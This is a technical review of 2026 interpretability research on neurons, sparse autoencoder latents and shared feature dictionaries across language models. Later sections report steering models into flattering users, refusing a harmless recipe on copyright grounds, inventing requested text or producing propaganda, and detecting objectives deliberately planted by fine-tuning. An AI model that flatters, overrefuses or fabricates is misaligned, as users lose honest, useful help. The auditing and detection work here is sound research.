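In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. The debate began in October with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay argues that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including the car feature that *Zoom In* described as spread over dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says that nothing later in the network reads the supposed hidden car feature. The essay estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

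*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion, appeared in November and studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many small blocks, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

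*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

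The strongest reply so far is that neurons could each have a clear function and still be too numerous for anyone to follow by hand. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families showed the same pattern. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together.

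Neither the Goodfire paper nor the Anthropic Fellows' work tests whether the same neurons recur in independently trained models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare neurons between models, but each pair is a model and its fine-tuned version, which starts from the same weights. The trends inneratom-ai found across four families concern how many neurons a model needs, but two models could need the same number and use them for different things.

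### Repeating the 2024 study with the new methods

The new methods would allow a fairer version of Gurnee and colleagues' test, which matched neurons only by when they fire and counted all activations, including the weak ones that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found to matter little. If a model trained from another seed had two separate "John" neurons, one for the password tool and one for the Gospel, neither would match Llama's single neuron closely, although all three make the same contribution. Researchers could instead describe a neuron in one model, search for neurons in another that fit the description, and check whether removing them has the same effect. They would still need a baseline, since a vague description such as "legal text" will fit many neurons. They should also compare concepts rather than exact lists of promoted tokens, which might differ between seeds as they did in *Contrastive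 Projection*.

If most neurons then had a counterpart, the method would largely explain the low share found in 2024. Researchers could label the neurons of one model and reuse many of the labels for a model trained from another seed. Neurons might instead be easy to interpret in every model but still not pair up. One model might have a single neuron for cars where another has several for different kinds of car. Groups of neurons would then match where single neurons don't, as Li and colleagues found in the early layers of image networks in 2015. If even groups failed to match, that would be evidence that the models had learned different concepts, which the 2024 study could not establish.

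The obstacle is the lack of suitable models. The 2026 results come from models with 8 billion to 35 billion parameters, while the largest Pythia models trained from multiple seeds have 410 million. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds, but its snapshots were not public when they wrote. A poor match between small Pythia models might therefore be weak evidence about larger models, especially since the predictions of models trained from different seeds agreed more at larger sizes.

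## Matching sparse autoencoder features between separately trained models

SAE latents should be easier to match between models than neurons are, because an SAE is designed to give each concept its own latent. In the usual procedure, called post-hoc matching, researchers train one SAE on each model, run both models on the same text, and pair the latents whose activations correlate. This procedure can be used even when the models represent the same concept with different directions or their activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

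As in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of neurons, a latent's match score is its highest correlation with any latent in the other model. Suppose that each SAE has only three latents and that the text is "In May Paris and Rome were hot." The activations might be:

| Latent | In | May | Paris | and | Rome | were | hot | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (months) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
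| A2 (cities) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 (weather) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B1 (cities) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (months) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 (mostly short function words) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

These give the following correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| A2 | 0.93 | −0.22 | −0.52 |
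| A3 | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.11 |

Because correlation ignores scale, A1 matches B2 perfectly even though B2's activations are half as large. A2 matches B1 well. A3 has no counterpart, but this method still pairs it with B3, so researchers need a cutoff or some other filter to discard such pairs.

A3 could lack a partner because model B doesn't represent weather, or because model B represents weather but its SAE has no latent for it, and the correlations would be the same in both cases.

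### Groups of latents in related models

Two models' latents can be arranged similarly even if they don't match one-to-one. For example, the latent for "king" might lie near the one for "queen" in both models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of resemblance in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They mainly compared Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. The models in each pair came from the same developer and shared a tokenizer, so the results provide little evidence about models from different developers.

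Each latent was paired with its most correlated counterpart. Pairs were then removed if their latents responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, if their top five tokens had no keyword in common, or if several latents had the same partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained.

They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining latents with two measures that ignore rotation. The first, SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis), reduces each model's set of directions to its main axes. It then finds weighted combinations of the axes in one model that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other, and averages the correlations. The second, representational similarity analysis (RSA), measures the distance between every pair of latents within each model. It gives a high score if latents that are close together in one model are also close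 together in the other.

The middle layers matched best. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for randomly shuffled pairs. Lan and colleagues compared the Llama models only at layer 25 of 32, where the SVCCA score was 0.3 after filtering left 7% of pairs. The first layer of each model never matched significantly better than chance.

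They also scored groups of latents that respond to words from one category. These are the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each family, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets:

| Concept group | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
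| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions scored well in both families. Countries came second in Pythia but did not differ significantly from chance in Gemma. Some groups had only 20 to 40 latents, so the exact ranking means little.

Shuffled pairs are an easy baseline to beat. Beating them shows that the matching found real counterparts among the latents that passed the filter, but the filter made agreement more likely by requiring a shared keyword. The low RSA scores also suggest that the resemblance is loose, because RSA depends on the distances between latents, while SVCCA allows the space to be stretched as well as rotated. The results therefore support weak universality for perhaps a fifth of the latents and do not explain why the rest did not qualify.

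### Two SAEs trained on the same model

The unmatched latents would be evidence that the models differ if SAEs reliably found the same latents in the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed for the SAEs' starting weights.

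Since both SAEs describe the same activations, Paulo and Belrose could compare the latents' directions without running any text through the model. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

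Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs, and the share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these "orphan" latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to word fragments. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE could have concluded that Pythia has no feature for such abbreviations.

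Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs that used more latents at a time. It was higher for older SAEs without a TopK limit. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

They also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed, which could inflate matches between layers of one model. Lan and colleagues used Gemma Scope too, but the effect on their comparison of the 2B and 9B models is harder to predict. Those models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions, so their SAEs can't have started from identical directions.

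### What the unstable latents represent

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured seed dependence for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent $i$ in a chosen SAE, they computed the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

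Here $e_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in SAE $k$, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable (they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (they reappeared in at most 5%).

This result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's 35% of orphans, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match, allowed several latents to share a partner, and used smaller dictionaries on a different model.

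The unstable latents also contributed less to the SAE's reconstructions. To compensate for their firing less often, the team switched off four times as many of them as stable latents, and the reconstructions still degraded much less. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases or broader groups of meanings.

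Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents are alternative descriptions of the same region of activation space. One SAE might cover a ten-dimensional region with ten directions, and another might cover it with ten different ones. Each set could describe every point in the region, but a direction in one set might have no close match in the other.

They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the other 80, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main axes of the unstable latents from one seed also described those from other seeds well. This is weaker evidence because the unstable latents effectively spanned about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap would occur by chance. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions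 in one SAE worked nearly as well on another, which is better evidence.

Noise from the text does not fully explain the instability. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had convincing automatic descriptions. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a latent will recur.

### Whether more data helps

An obvious remedy is to train SAEs for longer. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Using Paulo and Belrose's definition, they found the following shares of latents in common with the reference:

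| Model and type of SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

BatchTopK SAEs cap the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than at each token, and ReLU SAEs are an older type. Agreement rose with more data in every row, though reconstruction was already good. On Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. Researchers therefore can't tell from good reconstruction whether another SAE would contain the same latents.

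This experiment varied the amount of data and did not compare different seeds at a fixed amount. In two of the paper's three examples of matched latents, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, SAEs trained from different seeds would probably agree less than the table shows.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed, using up to 10 billion training tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early in training and then leveled off at about 8%, so more data removes some of the seed dependence but apparently not all of it.

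Undertrained SAEs can also make models look less alike. Lan and colleagues typically kept 20–30% of pairs when they used public SAEs, such as the Pythia SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2–4% when they used their own, trained on 100 million.

### Reading cross-model matches against a same-model control

Latents from two models can fail to match because the models differ or because the SAEs do. If two SAEs are trained on the same model with different seeds, any mismatch comes from the SAEs. The match rate between those SAEs is therefore the practical ceiling for a comparison between models. Suppose 30% of latents match between two models. If 90% match between two SAEs on the same model, the models probably represent many things differently. If only 32% match, the comparison shows almost no difference between the models.

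The control has to use the same measure, type of SAE, dictionary size and amount of training data as the main comparison. For example, Paulo and Belrose's 42% can't serve as the ceiling for a study that matches latents by correlation, because it is the share of latents that pass a cosine-similarity test.

Wang and colleagues used this control when they compared Pythia with Mamba, and found that most of the apparent mismatch came from the SAEs. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used it as a benchmark for their method of training one dictionary on several models. They trained a separate SAE on each of four models from different developers, with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because the tokenizers differed, they compared activations only where a token ended at the same point in the text for all four models.

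The median best correlation between latents from different models was 0.45, ranging from 0.40 to 0.51 depending on the pair of models. Between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds, it was 0.77. Changing only the SAE seed therefore lowers the correlation by 0.23 from a perfect 1, and changing the model lowers it by another 0.32. The same-model comparison covers only one pair of seeds on one model, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the developers' models.

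Here the cross-model median is only 58% of the same-model figure. The gap was much smaller in Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba, which have different architectures but share their training data and tokenizer. The four developers' models differ in both data and tokenizer, which suggests that these may affect the match more than architecture does. But the two studies used different types of SAE and different averages, so confirming this would require varying the data and the architecture separately.

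Lan and colleagues also ran a same-model control, but it can't serve as a ceiling for their main results. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from different seeds had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 when compared at the same layers. This is well below the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models, probably because the Pythia SAEs had seen only 100 million tokens. The same-model score was 0.94 for the older type of SAE on a one-layer model trained on children's stories. The ceiling for the Gemma comparison could be almost anywhere between 0.376 and 0.94, or higher.

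The ceiling also depends on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a less extreme, real example, in which a latent responded to the same kind of context in three training runs although its decoder similarities were only 0.65 and 0.79. A cutoff of 0.7 would have rejected one of those matches.

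Correlation has its own blind spot, because one SAE may have a single latent for cities where another has separate latents for cities in different regions. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a latent splits into parts that never fire together, its similarity to part $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the average squared activation of the original latent and $m_i$ is the contribution of part $i$. (Their version of correlation doesn't subtract the averages first.) Two equal parts would each score 0.71, and four would each score 0.5, although together they represent exactly the same thing. Ognev and colleagues' figure of 0.45 could therefore partly reflect features that the models share but their SAEs divide differently. Splitting also lowers the same-model score, however, so it explains the gap only if SAEs on different models divide features more differently than SAEs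 on one model do. To allow for splitting, Suvorikova and colleagues propose a method that can match one latent to several others at once.

Comparisons would be easier to interpret if developers published a same-model score with every SAE, as *Position* (2025) recommends. Researchers can also raise this score. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. If researchers did this for each model before matching latents between models, fewer failed matches would be caused by the SAEs.

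## One feature dictionary trained on several models

When researchers match latents after training, two models can look different just because their SAEs divide the same features differently. Training one dictionary on several models at once avoids this problem. Latent 500 is then the same entry for every model, so researchers can check directly which models use it. But this training rewards agreement between models, so it may create some of the agreement that researchers measure afterwards.

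### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary shared between models or layers, in 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the version for two models, A and B. Each model has its own encoder, which gives every latent in the shared dictionary a score. The crosscoder averages the two models' scores and keeps the highest ones, and each model's decoder then rebuilds that model's activations from the result. Leaving out the constant offsets, this is:

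$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B\big)\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}^A = W^A_{\text{dec}}\,z \qquad\qquad \hat{x}^B = W^B_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Each latent $i$ has one direction in model A, $d_i^A$, and another in model B, $d_i^B$. The lengths of these directions indicate how much the latent contributes to each model:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

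A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to model A. Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

Crosscoders have two weaknesses when used to compare models from different developers. They use both models' activations to determine which latents are active, so they aren't designed to analyze one model alone. Their training also favors shared latents, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error more than a latent that helps reconstruct only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that, on artificial data with known concepts, crosscoders consistently learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones.

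### How SharedSAE works

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that each model can also use the shared dictionary alone. They trained it on the four models from their matching experiment (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), reading the residual stream about 85% of the way through the layers. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Align the text.** One tokenizer may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". The program extends the shorter stretch of text until all four models have read the same characters, then takes each model's activation at the last token. In practice, 93% of the 4 million aligned stretches were a single token in every model.
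2. **Encode.** Each model's own encoder turns its activation vector into a list $a_m$ of 32,768 numbers, one for each latent.
3. **Vote.** Half the time, the models choose the 128 active latents together. Otherwise, one randomly chosen model chooses them for all four.
4. **Decode.** Each model's decoder rebuilds that model's activations from its own list. It also has to rebuild them from each of the other models' lists, after the program rescales those lists to the right overall size.

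In a joint vote, the program divides each model's list by its length before adding the lists together:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

This matters because the typical size of the four models' activations differs by a factor of about a thousand. Suppose that there are two models and three latents, and that only one latent can be active:

| | Cities | Months | Weather |
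|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 304 | 400 | 3 |
| Sum after dividing by length | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Adding the two lists directly selects months, to which model B doesn't respond at all. Dividing A's list by 500 and B's by 5 before adding selects cities, to which both models respond. In an early test without this division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

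The solo votes prepare the dictionary for use with one model at a time. In the same early setup, the dictionary explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's activations when those activations alone determined the latents. Adding solo votes to the training raised this to 73%.

### Results on four models

SharedSAE explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations when latents were selected separately for each model. Separate SAEs trained on each model explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as they did. Ognev and colleagues also measured how much predictive performance the models lost when their activations were replaced with their average. Using SharedSAE's reconstructions instead recovered 95.7% of that loss, compared with 96.3% for the separate SAEs. A crosscoder trained on the same four models explained only 57% of the variance.

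In the shared dictionary, the typical correlation between two models' activations on the same latent was 0.79. On the same text, the correlation for matching latents from separate SAEs was only 0.43. The shared dictionary's correlation was also slightly higher than the 0.77 for two SAEs trained on Qwen3.

Two different models can't be more alike than Qwen3 is to itself, so these figures reflect both how similar the models are and how consistently the dictionaries divide features into latents. A shared dictionary divides features the same way for every model. The figures make it more plausible that some of the gap between models in the matching experiment came from the SAEs.

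Descriptions also carried over between models, at least for latents that were easy to describe. In one test, an automated labeler described each of 90 latents four times, each time using only one model's strongest activations. For 88 latents, all four descriptions named the same concept. The sample was favorable because the team had picked most of the latents for high correlations and wide use across models. In a broader sample of 100 latents, only 17% had a shared description that was clear for at least one model. Those descriptions were also fairly clear for the other models, with an average score of 0.85 out of 1. Clear descriptions were similarly rare for separate SAEs.

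As in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, many of the matching latents respond to a single word, such as "free" or "United". Ognev and colleagues therefore also searched for more abstract latents, using pairs of texts that differed in one concept. Most candidates failed because they tracked a related topic instead, but six passed in all four models. One responds to praise in English and French, and another responds to expressions of uncertainty such as "perhaps" and "may be".

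### How much agreement comes from training

Ognev and colleagues tested the effect of the training objective by removing the requirement that each model's list also rebuild the other models' activations. In an early, smaller setup, the typical correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Of a latent's 50 strongest activations, the number that fell on the same text in all four models dropped from 20 to 10. But the dictionary rebuilt each model's own activations almost as well as before, so good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that the models share features.

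Joint voting can also inflate agreement, because it makes the same latents active in every model. SPARC, an earlier method for training shared dictionaries, had a typical correlation of 0.94 under joint voting, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90. When each model selected its latents on its own, SPARC's correlation fell to zero, largely because of rarely used latents, while SharedSAE's fell only to 0.79. With SharedSAE, the four models independently selected an average of 59 of 128 latents in common, compared with about three expected by chance.

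Solo voting removes the forced agreement during the test but not the effects of earlier training, since the encoders have already learned to agree. Several other controls narrow down what that training could have done:

| Control | Result | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the solo test on Wikipedia, which SharedSAE hadn't seen | Typical correlation of 0.72 | Agreement limited to the training corpus |
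| Translate activations directly from one model to another with a linear map | Explained 61% of the variance, against 73% through an early version of the shared dictionary | The dictionary being no better than a general linear translation |
| Train on artificial models with 512 known concepts | The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs did | Sharing a dictionary necessarily losing concepts |

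The models' activations also limit how much agreement training can create. Each encoder is little more than one matrix, and the team measured agreement on text it had not used for training. If Gemma's activations contained no information about uncertainty, no encoder could make the uncertainty latent respond to the same words in Gemma as in Qwen3. The results are therefore good evidence that all four models represent much of the same information and that a simple encoder can extract it.

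They are weaker evidence that the models use this information. All four models receive the same words, so their activations could contain a readable trace of a word or topic that later layers don't use. Attaching a model with random weights to the dictionary would be a useful further test. Any latents that still worked well would reflect the input text rather than anything the model had learned.

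### Whether the models use shared latents in the same way

The best evidence on whether models use shared features in the same way comes from changing their activations. Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model's residual stream and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The typical overlap between two models' tokens was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This overlap understates the agreement because the same idea can appear in different words. For example, a latent for layers of rock promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3.

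They also steered text with 12 of the latents by adding each latent's direction while the model wrote. At twice the latent's usual strength, the concept appeared in an extra 30–42% of continuations, while random latents had almost no effect. Latents for broad topics, such as religion or war reporting, worked in at least three of the models, but latents that only detect particular words, such as the names of months, didn't work in any.

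Ognev and colleagues call the functional agreement partial. They scored how well each description predicted the effect of changing a latent, and these scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 between models. The correlation was about 0.9 for scores based on when the latents respond. A description of what activates a latent is therefore more likely to hold in another model than a description of what the latent does.

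Two models could share individual features but connect them into different circuits. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, extended shared dictionaries across several layers to compare whole circuits in pairs of image-recognition models. For a given class, such as "rabbit", the features that appeared in both models' circuits were enough for 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy. Both models also had hundreds of other features that only one model's circuit used. These results favor shared circuits with some variation, but they come from image recognition, which is very different from most of what a language model does.

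### Attaching new models

A dictionary that works only for the models it was trained on could reflect compromises between them. Ognev and colleagues therefore trained SharedSAE on three models, froze the dictionary, and added a fourth model by training only a new encoder and decoder. They repeated this with each of the four models as the one added later. On average, the added model's reconstructions were 97.9% as good as those of its own SAE, and its latents correlated with the other models' as strongly as if it had been included in the original training.

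They also attached three other models to the full dictionary: an instruction-tuned Llama, Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, and Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most standard attention layers with a different design. All three reached at least 97% of the performance of their own SAEs. This test isn't fully independent either, since the new encoder learns partly from the latents that the original models select. But the original models' dictionary can't change to fit the added model, so the result is better evidence of shared features than agreement among the original four. Ognev and colleagues mention the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that models trained on similar data converge on related representations, as a possible explanation.

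Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first learned a common space of 3,072 dimensions, with a pair of linear adapters to carry each model's activations in and out. They then trained one ordinary SAE on that space. The four source models came from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 families. On the same text, any two of them shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61 (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either). OLMo 2 7B, which the team attached after freezing the common space, had the same level of overlap.

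However, the dictionary was explicitly trained to pull the models' representations of the same text together, so some similarity between their latents is expected. Kim and colleagues had also screened the models beforehand. They used a linear map to predict Llama's activations from each candidate's, then checked whether the prediction matched the right text among 4,096. This worked at least 98% of the time for four candidates. It worked less than 5% of the time for the other five, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, and the team excluded those five.

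The overlap of 0.6 therefore describes models already known to be compatible. The excluded models may still share many features with the others, since a smaller Gemma 3 model worked well with SharedSAE. But a method tested on selected models may not work on others.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether one model could continue from another's activations. They ran one model to its middle layer, translated its activation at the last token, and used the second model's upper layers to finish the prediction. The result matched the second model's usual next token 72–88% of the time, whereas the two unmodified models agreed 59–67% of the time. The translated activations were therefore usable, but the upper layers could still attend to the second model's own activations at every earlier token, so the test doesn't show that the two models could fully exchange their lower layers.

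### What a shared dictionary leaves out

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained a shared dictionary, or atlas, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then froze the atlas and attached a fifth model by training only a decoder for it. Finally, they trained a second SAE on the difference between the fifth model's activations and the atlas's reconstruction of them. In principle, this residual SAE captures what the fifth model represents and the other four do not.

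They tested this by fine-tuning each held-out model to promote something unusual, such as a fictional dessert brand or the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles. In all six test runs, the latent for the planted objective ranked first in the residual SAE. The team also tried an ordinary SAE and a two-model crosscoder on Mistral, and neither ranked such a latent first. However, a planted objective is fairly easy to find because the other models definitely don't have it.

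Natural differences are harder to interpret. These are the shares of variance that the atlas explained in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, depending on whether the model was one of the original four:

| | Among the original four | Attached later |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 27% |

Qwen has the lowest score when attached later, but the atlas also explains it poorly when it is one of the original four. Using the atlas's reconstruction raised Qwen's loss by 1.04 nats, compared with 0.27 for Mistral. In the residual SAE for Qwen, Wu and Che found latents for political text justifying emergency powers, media shutdowns during unrest, and limits on individual rights. Steering with these latents changed how Qwen framed such topics without affecting its answers to 100 unrelated prompts.

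Part of the unexplained variance probably comes from the method. The new model has only a decoder, so the original models determine which latents are active. When Ognev and colleagues attached models to their own dictionary this way, performance relative to a dedicated SAE fell from 98% to 80% for Gemma 3, and from 97% to 88% for Qwen3.5. A feature in the residual may therefore be exclusive to the new model, but confirming this requires a separate test.

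### Features found in only one model

Crosscoders are biased toward shared latents, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. In their main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents could reconstruct only model A's activations, another 5% only model B's, and the rest could reconstruct both. On artificial data, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

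They first checked that the shared latents connected the models. Without using the crosscoder, they had found a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B flatter the user. They translated this direction through the ten shared latents most similar to it. Adding the translated direction to Qwen3-8B made it flatter the user in much the same way. The crosscoder was never trained to transfer this behavior, so the result is stronger evidence that the models share features than the crosscoder's reconstruction scores are.

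The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening this latent made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. A latent reserved for Llama made that model assert American superiority.

The researchers' second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a GPT-OSS latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but not this one. They also found a CCP latent in the DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is hardly an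 independent replication.

To check that a latent was exclusive, they trained a separate linear map between the two models to translate the latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. The political and copyright latents all scored 5, the maximum. Over 30 prompts, the main CCP and American latents strongly affected the model they came from and had almost no effect on the other.

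Not every training run found the same latents:

| Latent | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| China's "debt trap" lending (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
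| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |

The CCP latent is the most reliable finding. Failing to find one of the other latents in a single run would be weak evidence that a model lacks it.

Neither method can estimate what share of features is exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken chose the 5% in advance, and the crosscoder had to fill the reserved space whether or not that many features were exclusive. In SharedSAE, a check of the latents that seemed specific to one model found only 24 (0.07% of the dictionary) that no other model responded to. But SharedSAE's training discourages such latents, so exclusive features could account for part of the variance it fails to explain.

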